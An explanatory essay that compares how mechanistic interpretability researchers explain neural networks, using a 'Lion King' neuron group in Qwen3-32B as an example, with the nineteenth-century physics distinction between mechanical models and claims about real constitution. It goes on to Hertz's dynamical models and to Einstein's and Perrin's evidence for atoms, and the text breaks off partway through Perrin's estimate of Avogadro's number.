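# Interpretability explanations of neural networks: mechanical models or claims about real internal constitution

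## The question and the parts of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal workings. Mathematically, a neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, and nobody writes down the steps the finished network will use to answer a question. Interpretability researchers try to recover those steps afterwards.

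One example of an interpretability finding, from autumn 2026, concerns Qwen3-32B, a language network from the Chinese company Alibaba. The network answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of the film *The Lion King*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata singled out a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons, small units that each compute one number. Without these neurons, the network answers "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports that removing them lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 0.91.

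The particular mistake matters because the riddle takes two steps. Yavuz's own version asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer it, the network has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. With the group gone, it completes only the first step.

### Two readings of the Lion King group

Anyone can download the network and confirm that the 18 neurons exist. People can still dispute whether these 18 belong together as a group, and whether "Lion King" describes what they do.

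One can treat "the Lion King group" simply as a tool for predicting what the network does. The phrase then only has to help someone who thinks of the 18 neurons as a unit concerned with the film predict how certain answers will change when that unit is removed. Alternatively, one can take the group to be a real part of the network, roughly as a gearbox is part of a car, that functions whether or not anyone has identified it.

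The difference matters if another researcher finds 18 different neurons whose removal also produces "Simba". Researchers who treat the groups as predictive devices can use whichever is more convenient, but those who claim to have found a part of the network have to work out which group produces "Scar" in an ordinary run, or how both contribute. The number 18 raises a similar problem, because a device can be any convenient size, but there should be some reason why a real part ends where it does. Yavuz points out that the public write-up does not report how Goodfire chose the group's size or removed the neurons, and his own tests on smaller networks suggest that a few neurons are often enough.

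Both attitudes have supporters in the field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a "mechanistic realism", which holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, and a pragmatic view, which judges explanations by their usefulness on concrete tasks. Cammarata uses realist wording in saying that a network's "own mechanisms are its legible building blocks". Common usage does not settle the matter, because interpretability researchers have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes.

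The word "model" has two meanings here. Engineers use it for the trained system itself, as in "language model", while physicists use it for a representation of the system they study. From here on, "network" means the trained AI system and "model" means a representation of something.

### What happens inside a network

Qwen3-32B is a transformer, the design behind most current AI assistants. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then goes through a series of layers. A layer does not replace the list. It computes another list of the same length and adds it on, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after any layer as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling:

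h = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + …

Here h₀ is the starting list, and each layer adds two terms. The A terms come from attention, which moves information between positions in the text. This lets what the network has computed at "Pride Lands" affect what it does at the question mark. The M terms come from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The 0.91 and 0.24 for "Scar" are such probabilities.

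Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as one hidden unit of an MLP, whose output is a single number called its activation. In the textbook design, the neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons in Qwen networks instead compute two such sums, pass one through the function and multiply it by the other. "Activation" can also mean a list of numbers, such as the residual stream at a given layer.

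*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the residual stream. For neuron *i*, the activation is written aᵢ and the vector vᵢ. The weights fix vᵢ, while aᵢ depends on the text. The simplest way to remove a neuron is to set aᵢ to zero. This drops the term aᵢvᵢ from the sum, so every later layer computes from a slightly different stream. Removing the Lion King group this way would delete 18 such terms.

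The eighteen deleted neurons are a very small part of the network. Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the network in the riddle, has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all, according to the website *Neuron Persona Library*. Eighteen neurons would be about 0.004 percent of that total, and an even smaller share of the neurons in Qwen3-32B.

### Features and circuits

Single neurons were the obvious place to look for meaning, but many respond to unrelated things. A famous one in the early image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity.

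Much of the field therefore turned from neurons to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences it. This structure is usually a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations or of many entries in the residual stream. In the strongest version of this idea, the whole stream is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, with weights that depend on the text. Researchers usually find the directions by training a second network to express the activations in terms of them. Some researchers have since gone back to neurons, and Tigges and colleagues defend this as a way to study the network "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy".

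The ambiguity of the word "feature" bears directly on the two readings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use it for a component of the network, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Somebody who reports "a Golden Gate Bridge feature" may have found a distinct part of the network, or only that mentions of the bridge correlate with some pattern in its activations. It is safer to keep "feature" for the property and to say "direction" or "neuron" for whatever carries it.

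Researchers can draw a network's computation as a diagram, with components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows. A circuit is a part of this diagram that they claim carries out one behaviour. Cammarata's group comes from an attribution graph, a diagram that traces how strongly each active unit contributed to one particular answer. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes how researchers built such graphs out of learned features and then gathered related features into "supernodes", such as one for "capital" and one for the state of Texas. They then tested the connections by disturbing them. The paper calls the result a "circuit-level surrogate", though "surrogate" means a stand-in and "circuit" suggests wiring that was already there. The researchers obtained readable graphs for only about 35 percent of prompts.

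### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about the inside of a network rest on reading activations, on changing them, or on inspecting the weights.

Reading usually means training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text or the output from the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of refusal, where a network declines a harmful request. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the network will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal, much as a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it.

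Researchers can avoid that problem by intervening, which means changing an activation mid-computation and letting the network continue. Yavuz distinguishes four ways to do this with neurons: setting them to zero, setting them to their average, giving them the values they had on some other text, and patching, which copies in their values from a text chosen for the purpose. Joshi and colleagues write the probability of output y when the experimenter imposes the value h as p(y | do(h)), to distinguish it from p(y | h), the probability of y when h merely occurs. The Lion King result comes from an intervention, and the random control strengthens it.

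Still, according to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows only that changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. It leaves open whether they are *the* refusal mechanism. The *Neuron Persona Library* is an extreme case. It pushed every neuron of Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the network who it was. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the network replied, "I am a smallpox virus." The effect is real, but the added vector can be 1.25 times as long as the residual stream typically is, so it would be rash to infer that neuron 271 has anything to do with smallpox when left alone.

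Inspecting weights does not disturb the network. Because a neuron's output vector never changes, one can study what it contributes whenever the neuron is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John, so the same neuron can get one label from its inputs and another from its output. The output vector alone does not show when the neuron will fire, since that depends on what earlier layers have added to the stream.

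### Complete access and continuing disagreement

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly, can compute its output for any input, and can intervene anywhere to arbitrary precision. They compare this to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move each atom at will. Yet researchers do not understand the networks they build, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

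Experts disagree about how much they understand. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, have one main function. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood portion of top networks at less than 0.01 percent, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The two figures measure different things, and one could know the function of every neuron without knowing how they work together. Still, experts on jet engines would be unlikely to differ this much about how well they understand them.

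Cammarata's change of mind is more telling. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, and they took it as evidence of superposition. Although the circuit they described is the same, he now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network picks up that combination.

Interpreting a trained network is hard partly because there is no original source code to check the interpretation against. A common picture of the field's aim hides this difficulty. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which Elhage and colleagues liken that aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A compiled program normally has source code that someone wrote, so a reconstruction could in principle be checked against it. There may still be a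 fact about which algorithm a trained network runs, even though no one wrote that algorithm.

Around 1900, physicists facing a similar choice distinguished a mechanical model from a claim about a system's actual constitution. A mechanical model is a real or imagined mechanism that reproduces the system's behaviour, while a claim about constitution is about which parts exist in the system and produce that behaviour. The distinction is useful because a mechanical model can serve every purpose we have for it and still be no guide to what the system contains. Evidence that an explanation works is therefore not necessarily evidence that its parts are real, and we have to say what further evidence would show that they are. Scientists did come to accept atoms as real when they were still hidden parts, so we can look at what persuaded them.

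The parallel is imperfect for neurons, since nobody doubts that they exist, whereas physicists could doubt that atoms did. It fits better for features, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken to subatomic particles that researchers "must posit and discover". They also adapt the old distinction to networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. "First Simba, then Scar" is behaviourally faithful if it yields the network's answers to the riddle and its variants. For it to be explanatorily faithful as well, the network's activations would have to go through something that corresponds to Simba on the way to Scar.

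## What a mechanical model was around 1900

In 1902 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* published an article titled "Model" by the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, which it reprinted in 1911. Much of the article describes physical objects, such as a sculptor's wax figure, geometers' plaster surfaces, and machines that imitate wave motion. But Boltzmann also described a change in what physicists thought a theory was for.

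He called older theoretical physics "direct", because its main aim was to find out the internal structure of matter as it actually exists. Physicists of that school meant their descriptions literally. They took bodies to consist of tiny points that act on each other across empty space, much as the Sun acts on the planets in Newton's theory. They explained heat as the motion of invisible particles, and light as a disturbance in the ether, a medium they thought filled the universe. For electricity and magnetism they added special fluids, also made of particles.

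The electric fluids led to hypotheses that Boltzmann considered artificial and improbable. In his account, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell responded with theories that still described mechanisms, but said explicitly that he did not believe these existed in nature. Maxwell used them to reproduce the phenomena, and expected only some similarity to what was really happening. This freed physicists from having to find the actual structure, so they could use several mechanisms for the same phenomenon and choose each for its particular advantages.

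Boltzmann extended the point to thinking in general. He wrote that we attach a concept to each thing "without implying complete similarity between thing and thought". The resemblance lies mainly in how the concepts are connected. In musical notation, for example, higher notes are written higher on the stave, although ink is nothing like sound.

Physicists could accept all of this and still believe in hidden parts. Boltzmann, for example, spent much of his career defending atoms. Howard (2012), in *Maxwell, Boltzmann, and Hertz on Models and Analogies in Physics*, warns against reading too much into the use of models in this period, since a physicist might think that a set of equations can be understood only through a model and still not believe in the model.

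### Maxwell's analogies and vortices

Maxwell had explained his method almost half a century earlier in *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, a paper he read in 1855 and 1856. He wrote that physicists who simplified what they knew about electricity by reducing it to a mathematical formula would lose sight of the phenomena, while those who adopted a physical hypothesis would risk overlooking facts that did not suit it. He proposed using physical analogies instead. He defined these as a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another", which lets a person think in concrete terms without believing that the two subjects are the same underneath.

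His main example compares heat with gravity. Suppose a small source inside a large uniform block gives out S joules of heat per second. Once the flow is steady, all of that heat has to cross every sphere one might draw around the source. A sphere of radius r has area 4πr², so the flow through each unit of area is

S / 4πr²

The gravitational pull of a small body also falls with the square of the distance. One can therefore turn a solved problem about attraction into a solved problem about heat by replacing "centre of attraction" with "source of heat", "pull" with "flow of heat", and "potential" with "temperature". Maxwell credited this discovery to William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Physicists believed that heat passes between neighbouring bits of material, whereas gravity acts between distant bodies, but Maxwell observed that someone who knew only the formulas could not tell the two subjects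 apart.

Light changes direction when it enters glass or water, just as a particle does when it passes through a narrow region of intense force. Many physicists had once concluded from this analogy that light consists of particles. The analogy fails for the speed of light, however, and by 1856 physicists no longer claimed that the mechanism was real. Maxwell could still recommend the same mechanism for certain problems "without danger, as an artificial method".

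Maxwell imagined electric force as an incompressible fluid flowing through tubes that fill all of space. The direction of a tube at each point gives the direction of the force there. The fluid moves faster where the tube is narrower, so its speed can represent the strength of the force. Maxwell said he was not trying to establish a physical theory of a science in which he had "hardly made a single experiment".

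His next mechanism was much more elaborate. In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62) he supposed that a magnetic field consists of many tiny vortices spinning about the lines of magnetic force. If two neighbouring wheels turn in the same direction, their touching edges move in opposite directions and grind against each other. Engineers solve this by putting a small "idle wheel" between them, and Maxwell did the same with layers of small particles that roll between the vortices without slipping. In this model, an electric current is a general movement of these particles in one direction. When they pass from one molecule of the medium to the next, they may meet resistance, which turns electrical energy into heat, as happens in a wire carrying a current.

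Maxwell added the rolling particles to make the mechanism run. He called them somewhat awkward and wrote that he was not proposing them as a connection that exists in nature. But he thought the spinning in the same mechanism was probably real. Michael Faraday had found that a magnet can rotate the plane of polarised light as it passes through glass, and Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) treats this as good evidence that something in a magnetic field does rotate.

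A mechanical model can lead to an important discovery even if most of its parts do not exist, as Maxwell's vortex model did. When Maxwell made the vortices elastic, he could calculate how fast a disturbance would travel through them, and the answer came within about two percent of the measured speed of light. He concluded that light is a wave in the same medium that carries electric and magnetic effects. Physicists have since dropped the vortices, the idle wheels and the medium, but kept the conclusion that light is electromagnetic.

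### Kelvin's demand and Duhem's complaint

Kelvin said in a lecture in Baltimore in 1884 that he was never satisfied until he could make a mechanical model of a thing, and that without one he did not understand it. He meant a working model, whose parts push and turn each other according to ordinary mechanics.

*Mechanics without Mechanisms* (Eisenthal, 2018) describes one of Kelvin's models of the ether. The model is a network of spheres, each at the centre of a tetrahedron formed by four others. Rigid bars join neighbouring spheres, and the ends of the bars can slide over the spheres, so the network is flexible. Each bar contains two small gyroscopes. A spinning gyroscope resists being turned, so the network springs back when something rotates its bars, unlike an ordinary elastic solid, which resists changes of shape. Kelvin declared that this resistance to rotation was just the property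 the ether needed.

It is harder to say whether he thought the ether contained gyroscopes. Many physicists of the time hoped eventually to find a mechanism that showed the ether's true nature. They had a precedent in the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a swarm of tiny colliding balls. Eisenthal notes that the theory's admirers took this to be at least roughly what a gas is like. A model of the ether could therefore be both an aid to understanding and a first attempt at describing what the ether really was, and its builders did not always say which they intended.

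The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem disliked mechanical models. In *La théorie physique* (1906), he described opening a British book on electricity, by Oliver Lodge, and finding cords running over pulleys, drums and toothed wheels. He wrote that he had expected the orderly dwelling of reason and found himself in a factory. His more serious complaint was that Kelvin used incompatible mechanisms for different properties of matter without trying to reconcile them. Duhem thought a physical theory should be a single logical system of mathematical laws.

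Whether this inconsistency is a fault depends on what one claims for the models, as it does with rival groups of Lion King neurons. Two incompatible models can both be useful for prediction, but they cannot both be true accounts of what the ether is made of. Duhem's objection therefore applies most strongly to someone who switches between treating models as predictive tools and treating them as true accounts without noticing.

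### Hertz's images and the three tests

While British physicists worked with analogies, German-speaking physicists developed a more general account of how theories represent things. Suárez (2024), in *The emergence of the modelling attitude*, traces this account through Hermann von Helmholtz, Heinrich Hertz and Boltzmann. Hertz, who had produced the electromagnetic waves that Maxwell's theory predicted, gave the account its most exact form in a book on mechanics published posthumously in 1894.

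Hertz says in the introduction that we form "images" of external things, and that these have to meet one basic requirement. Whatever follows from the image in thought must be an image of whatever follows from the thing in nature. An astronomer, for example, represents the Moon's position tonight by a few numbers and calculates new numbers for next week. These should be the same numbers she would write down if she waited a week and measured again. In modern notation, let f(s) be the image of a state s. Let N be what nature does to the state over some period, and let C be the corresponding calculation. Then the requirement is

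C(f(s)) = f(N(s))

Hertz added that we do not need images to agree with things in any other respect, and that we cannot know whether they do. Since many images could satisfy the requirement, he gave three tests for comparing them:

- An image is permissible if it is logically consistent.
- It is correct if it meets the basic requirement, so that its consequences agree with what happens.
- It is appropriate to the degree that it captures more of the essential relations between things (Hertz calls this being distinct) and contains fewer "superfluous or empty relations" (being simple).

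Hertz allowed for some empty relations in any image, because our minds produce the images and shape them. Boltzmann thought Hertz's list of criteria was too long. In an 1897 lecture that Howard quotes, he argued that a correct and economical theory will conform to the laws of thought anyway, so it needs no separate test of permissibility.

Hertz applied the tests to a piece of iron resting on a table, and the example shows what he meant by an empty relation. Hüttemann quotes the passage at length in *Pluralism and the Hypothetical in Heinrich Hertz's Philosophy of Science*. Nothing is happening to the iron, and an unprejudiced person would say that no forces are present. According to the usual mechanics, however, gravitational, magnetic, electrical and molecular forces act on every atom of the iron. Some are strong enough to tear it apart, but they all happen to cancel. Hertz accepted this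 account as correct, because it rightly predicts that the iron stays put, but he thought it was needlessly complicated.

Hertz's alternative has no fundamental forces. It uses only space, time and mass, and one law, which says that a free system moves at a constant rate along the straightest path the connections between its parts allow. When a visible body seems to respond to a force, Hertz supposes that it is connected to other masses we cannot see. For instance, a sealed box with a spinning gyroscope inside resists being turned, as if an outside force were acting on it.

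Readers asked what these hidden masses were. Helmholtz regretted the lack of examples. Boltzmann tried to construct some but could not find plausible ones even for simple cases, and Ernst Mach, another Austrian physicist, complained of "fantastic" fictions. Eisenthal replies that they misunderstood the purpose of the hidden masses. On his reading, the masses rule out knowledge of underlying parts, and Hertz was not proposing hidden machinery for others to discover. Hertz's definition of a dynamical model explains how hidden masses could rule out such knowledge.

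### Hertz's definition of a dynamical model

The definition is in section 418 of Hertz's book, *Die Prinzipien der Mechanik* (1910 printing). It applies to material systems, meaning collections of point masses with connections between them. One describes the position of such a system with a list of numbers, its coordinates. If a connection limits which positions are possible, one writes it as an equation between the coordinates. One system is a dynamical model of another if it is possible to choose coordinates so that:

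1. both systems have the same number of coordinates;
2. once the coordinates are suitably paired, the same equations of connection hold in both;
3. with that pairing, the same expression gives the size of a displacement in both.

The third condition brings in mass. Hertz measures how far a system has moved by averaging over all its matter, so that heavy parts count for more. For point masses m₁, m₂ and so on, with total mass M, which move small distances d₁, d₂ and so on, the size of the displacement ds is given by

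M ds² = m₁d₁² + m₂d₂² + …

Two dumbbells can illustrate the definition. Each consists of two weights joined by a rigid rod of negligible mass. Two free points would need six coordinates, but the rod removes one, so five are enough: three for the centre of mass and two angles for the direction of the rod. Eisenthal, in *Models and Multiplicities*, uses this case to explain degrees of freedom, and points out that symmetrical and asymmetrical dumbbells can both have five without being models of each other. It depends on the third condition. If one works out ds for a dumbbell of length l, the masses and the length enter only through the quantity

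m₁m₂l² / (m₁ + m₂)²

For two 1 kg weights on a rod of 1 metre, this equals 0.25. Weights of 0.5 kg and 1.5 kg on the same rod give 0.1875, so this dumbbell is not a model of the first. Lengthening its rod to about 1.155 metres brings the value back to 0.25. All three of Hertz's conditions then hold, even though the weights and rods are different. If both dumbbells start with the same position, direction and motion in these coordinates, their coordinates will always match.

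Hertz concludes from the definition that the relation is symmetric, so if A is a model of B, then B is a model of A. He also concludes that two models of a third system are models of each other. In the everyday sense of the word, by contrast, a toy train is a model of a locomotive but not the reverse. Hertz's relation does not mark one system as the original and the other as the copy. Showing that a mechanism is a dynamical model of a system shows that the two match, which gives no more reason to look for the mechanism's parts in the system than to look for the system's parts in the mechanism.

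Infinitely many physically different systems can be models of the same system. Knowing one of these models, which may be much simpler than the system itself, is enough to predict how the system will move. People who can observe only the paired coordinates cannot tell these systems apart, however much they differ in the number and arrangement of their parts. So, according to Hertz, if there may be hidden masses that no balance can weigh, we can never learn more about the connections in nature than that our mechanics provides a model of them. He compared the relation between a model and its system to the relation between our minds and the world.

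The limit depends on what one can observe. Hertz says that watching a system's natural motions cannot take us beyond a model "without direct determination of its masses", and with the two dumbbells a pair of scales would settle the matter. A researcher studying a neural network has something like the scales, since they can inspect every weight and activation. Hertz's result therefore applies to explanations that rest only on matching a network's outputs, and does not rule out learning more by looking inside.

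### Whether one image could be uniquely right

Hertz wrote that "various images of the same objects are possible", and Boltzmann took this to mean that physicists should not look for one absolutely correct theory. The historian Gregor Schiemann reads Hertz similarly and speaks of a loss of truth. Hüttemann disagrees with both and argues that Hertz expected several images only while the evidence was incomplete.

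When Hertz compared his own mechanics with the customary version, he wrote that "only the one or the other of the two images can be correct", and looked forward to a decisive battle between them. He also expected gradual testing to lead eventually to the most appropriate image. He had already seen something similar happen in electricity, where several theories competed before his experiments, and afterwards he regarded Maxwell's as confirmed.

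But Hertz thought he had confirmed a system of equations. He wrote that "Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations", and he counted any theory that leads to the same equations as a form of the same theory. He called pictures of what lies behind the equations a "gay garment", which we may choose as we please. On this definition, one theory could prevail over its rivals while many accounts of the underlying mechanism remained possible. Hüttemann's argument about the fundamental laws is convincing, and it is compatible with Hertz's remarks about dynamical models, which concern the parts.

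Hertz was not entirely consistent about this. He concluded from his experiments that electric action takes time to travel through space, and he considered this their most important philosophical result. It is a claim about what happens between bodies as well as about equations. He also hoped physicists would one day trace apparent action at a distance to motions in a medium with rigidly connected parts. So he seems to have thought that experiments could establish some facts about what we cannot see directly, even though a match between motions could not.

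### A spring and a circuit

Two systems with no parts in common can follow the same equation, and Boltzmann's article mentions a practical use for this. Electrical conduction and the internal friction of gases can follow the same differential equation, so a physicist can solve a difficult problem about gases by measuring currents in a suitable electrical model.

A 1 kg weight hangs on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre. A separate electrical circuit has a coil with an inductance of 1 henry and a capacitor of 0.25 farad. In this example, the spring has no friction and the circuit has no resistance.

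| | Weight on a spring | Electrical circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What oscillates | displacement x from the resting position | charge q on the capacitor |
| Its rate of change | velocity | current |
| What opposes changes in that rate | mass, 1 kg | inductance, 1 henry |
| What drives it back towards zero | stiffness, 4 N/m | 1 / capacitance = 4 per farad |
| Equation | x″ + 4x = 0 | q″ + 4q = 0 |

The two dashes stand for the rate of change of the rate of change. The solutions oscillate with an angular frequency equal to the square root of 4, which is 2 radians per second, or one full cycle about every 3.14 seconds. If one releases the weight from 0.1 metres and starts the capacitor with 0.1 coulombs, then after t seconds

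x = 0.1 cos 2t and q = 0.1 cos 2t

The two systems even have the same energy, 0.02 joules, although one has a weight where the other has a coil. Neither is yet a dynamical model of the other by Hertz's strict definition. He defined the relation for material systems, and he would have needed hidden masses to account for the spring's pull and for the circuit. The two do meet his basic requirement for images, because we can calculate what either will do by watching the other.

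The weight and the circuit also continue to match in certain experiments. Doubling the mass lowers the weight's angular frequency to about 1.41, and doubling the inductance does the same to the circuit's. Halving the displacement in mid-swing changes the weight's later behavior in the same way that halving the charge changes the circuit's. An intervention therefore does not automatically reveal what a system is made of, because the two systems can still match if the quantity changed in one has a counterpart in the other. Telling them apart requires an intervention with no such counterpart, such as shaking the table, which disturbs the weight but not the charge.

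### A definition

A mechanical model of a system is a mechanism, real or imagined, that meets four requirements. It has definite parts whose interactions determine what it will do from any starting state. A fixed rule specifies which of its quantities stand for which quantities of the system. If the two start in corresponding states, they remain so, to a stated accuracy and under stated conditions. Its proposer does not claim that its parts exist in the system.

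A scale model, by contrast, is supposed to resemble the original in its parts, and for that reason it may fail to behave like the original. Boltzmann's example is a flying machine that can lift its own weight when small but not when enlarged. A machine ten times as long, wide and high has 100 times the wing area but 1,000 times the weight. A coil and a capacitor imitate this particular spring better than a miniature of it would, even though they look nothing like a spring.

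A bare formula, such as x″ + 4x = 0, predicts the motion of the weight, but it has no parts that one could picture pushing or pulling each other. Some physicists preferred such formulas. The German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff said that he aimed to describe phenomena, not explain them, and his followers looked mainly for equations. Kelvin would have said that they did not yet understand the phenomena.

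A hypothesis about hidden parts can describe the same mechanism as a mechanical model, but its author claims that the parts exist. Anyone who claimed that space really is full of Maxwell's idle wheels would have been making such a hypothesis, and would have needed evidence for the wheels beyond the fact that the mechanism worked. A mechanical model isn't necessarily false, however. Its author may not know whether the parts exist, and they may turn out to be real.

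## How atoms came to be accepted as real constituents

The claim that a gas consists of separate molecules, which cause its pressure by hitting the walls of its container, is a claim about the gas's constitution, or a constitution claim. A mechanical model that represents the gas as a swarm of colliding balls gives the same pressures. But the constitution claim also implies that a jar of gas contains a definite number of molecules, each with a definite weight, whether or not anyone can determine them.

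In 1900 leading scientists still disagreed about whether atoms and molecules were real. By about 1912 nearly all of them accepted that they were, so we can look at which evidence convinced the doubters.

### The case against atoms

Ernst Mach thought the purpose of science was to describe experience as economically as possible. Preston (2008), in *Mach and Hertz's mechanics*, recounts that Mach used atoms as a working hypothesis in 1862 but had firmly rejected them by 1872, after which he regarded them as convenient fictions at best. Hertz was convinced that matter consists of atoms, but he thought physicists knew too little about their shape, connections and motions to build a theory on them.

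The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Georg Helm wanted to replace atoms with energy. Their programme, energetics, explained physical changes through laws about how energy changes form. But van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, points out that energetics had hidden quantities of its own and its supporters had to invent new kinds of energy for particular cases. So the opponents of atoms did not reject them simply because they could not be seen.

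Critics of atomism also had good scientific objections. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree at constant pressure than at constant volume. According to the kinetic theory, the ratio between the two amounts is (n + 2)/n, where n is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. A smooth hard ball can move in three directions, which gives 5/3, or about 1.67. Experiments gave 1.4, and Maxwell wrote in 1860 that this "overturns the whole hypothesis". A rigid dumbbell can move in five ways, which gives 7/5, or 1.4, and Boltzmann proposed this as a model of some molecules. But physicists had other reasons to think that molecules vibrate, and including the vibrations lowers the predicted ratio below 1.4. Critics therefore considered the dumbbell an arbitrary fix.

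Boltzmann defended atoms cautiously. Ribeiro and Videira's *Theory assessment and reality in Boltzmann's epistemological thinking* quotes his description of a branch of molecular theory as "a picture that boldly transcends pure facts of observation". He said physicists should give up the theory's hypotheses once they could understand the same relations more clearly another way, and he admitted that real molecules were not dumbbells in every respect. He worried mainly that energetics would become a dogma and shut down work on atoms. He died in 1906, two years before the decisive experiments.

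The most serious gap in the chemical evidence for atoms was that it didn't show how big they were. Chemists knew that an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but not what either weighs. Perrin explained in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), that all of chemistry's laws and formulas would stay the same if every atom were a thousand or a billion times smaller. The chemical evidence therefore fitted infinitely many accounts of what matter contains. To choose between them, physicists needed Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance (32 grams of oxygen, for example). Estimates from the viscosity of gases ranged from 4 × 10²³ to 12 × 10²³ and relied on doubtful assumptions, such as that molecules are spheres.

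### Einstein's prediction

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown studied tiny grains in water and saw that they never stopped jiggling. In *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (1909), the French physicist Jean Perrin credits his colleague Louis-Georges Gouy with ruling out the ordinary explanations in 1888. Perrin reports that the motion continued at night in a country basement, far from any traffic, and also when Gouy evened out the temperature or made the light a thousand times weaker. Neighbouring grains moved independently, which they would not do if currents were carrying them. The remaining explanation was that water molecules were knocking the grains about.

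Albert Einstein turned this into a numerical prediction in 1905. He recalled later, in words that van Fraassen reprints, that he was looking for facts that would "guarantee as much as possible the existence of atoms". A grain changes speed and direction too quickly for anyone to measure its true speed. Einstein therefore asked how far the grain would be from its starting point after a time t. He used the square of the distance, because movements to the left and right cancel out on average. His argument has three steps:

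1. If a grain wanders at random, its mean squared displacement along one axis is ⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt. Here D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly a crowd of such grains spreads out.
2. Suppose a constant force F pulls the grains in one direction. A sphere of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η then drifts at a speed of F/(6πηa). The grains pile up on one side until diffusion carries as many back as the force brings. Einstein assumed that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule, so that the gas laws determine how steep the pile becomes. The two flows then balance only if D = RT/(6πηaN), where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature.
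3. Putting the two equations together gives

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

Apart from N, everything in this formula is measurable. Take a grain with a radius of 0.5 micrometres in water at 20 °C, so that T is 293 kelvin and η is about 0.001 pascal-seconds. With the modern value of N, 6.02 × 10²³, the prediction for one minute is

⟨x²⟩ = (8.314 × 293 × 60) / (3π × 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 6.02 × 10²³) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ m²

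The square root is about 7.2 micrometres, so the typical distance the grain moves in one minute is about seven times its width. This distance grows with the square root of time, so it only doubles in four minutes. It also depends on N, which chemistry had not settled. If N were 100 times larger, the grain would typically move only 0.72 micrometres in a minute. If water were perfectly continuous, N would be infinite and the grain would not move at all.

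### How Perrin measured N

Perrin's first method, which did not use Einstein's formula, compared grains suspended in water with the molecules of air. The density of air halves with about every 6 kilometres of height. If grains in water behave like enormous molecules, they should thin out in the same way, but over a much shorter distance because they are so heavy. To test this, Perrin needed grains of equal size. He made them from gamboge, a yellow plant resin, and in his most careful separation he spent months centrifuging a kilogram of it to obtain a few tenths of a gram.

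In one series he counted 13,000 grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres. For every 100 grains at the lowest level, he found 47, 22.6 and 12 at levels 30, 60 and 90 micrometres higher. The gas laws predict that

(RT/N) ln(n₀/n) = wh

where n₀ and n are the numbers of grains at two levels a height h apart, and w is the weight of one grain in water, here about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. Comparing the top level with the bottom one gives

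N = 8.314 × 293 × ln(100/12) / (8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 9 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³

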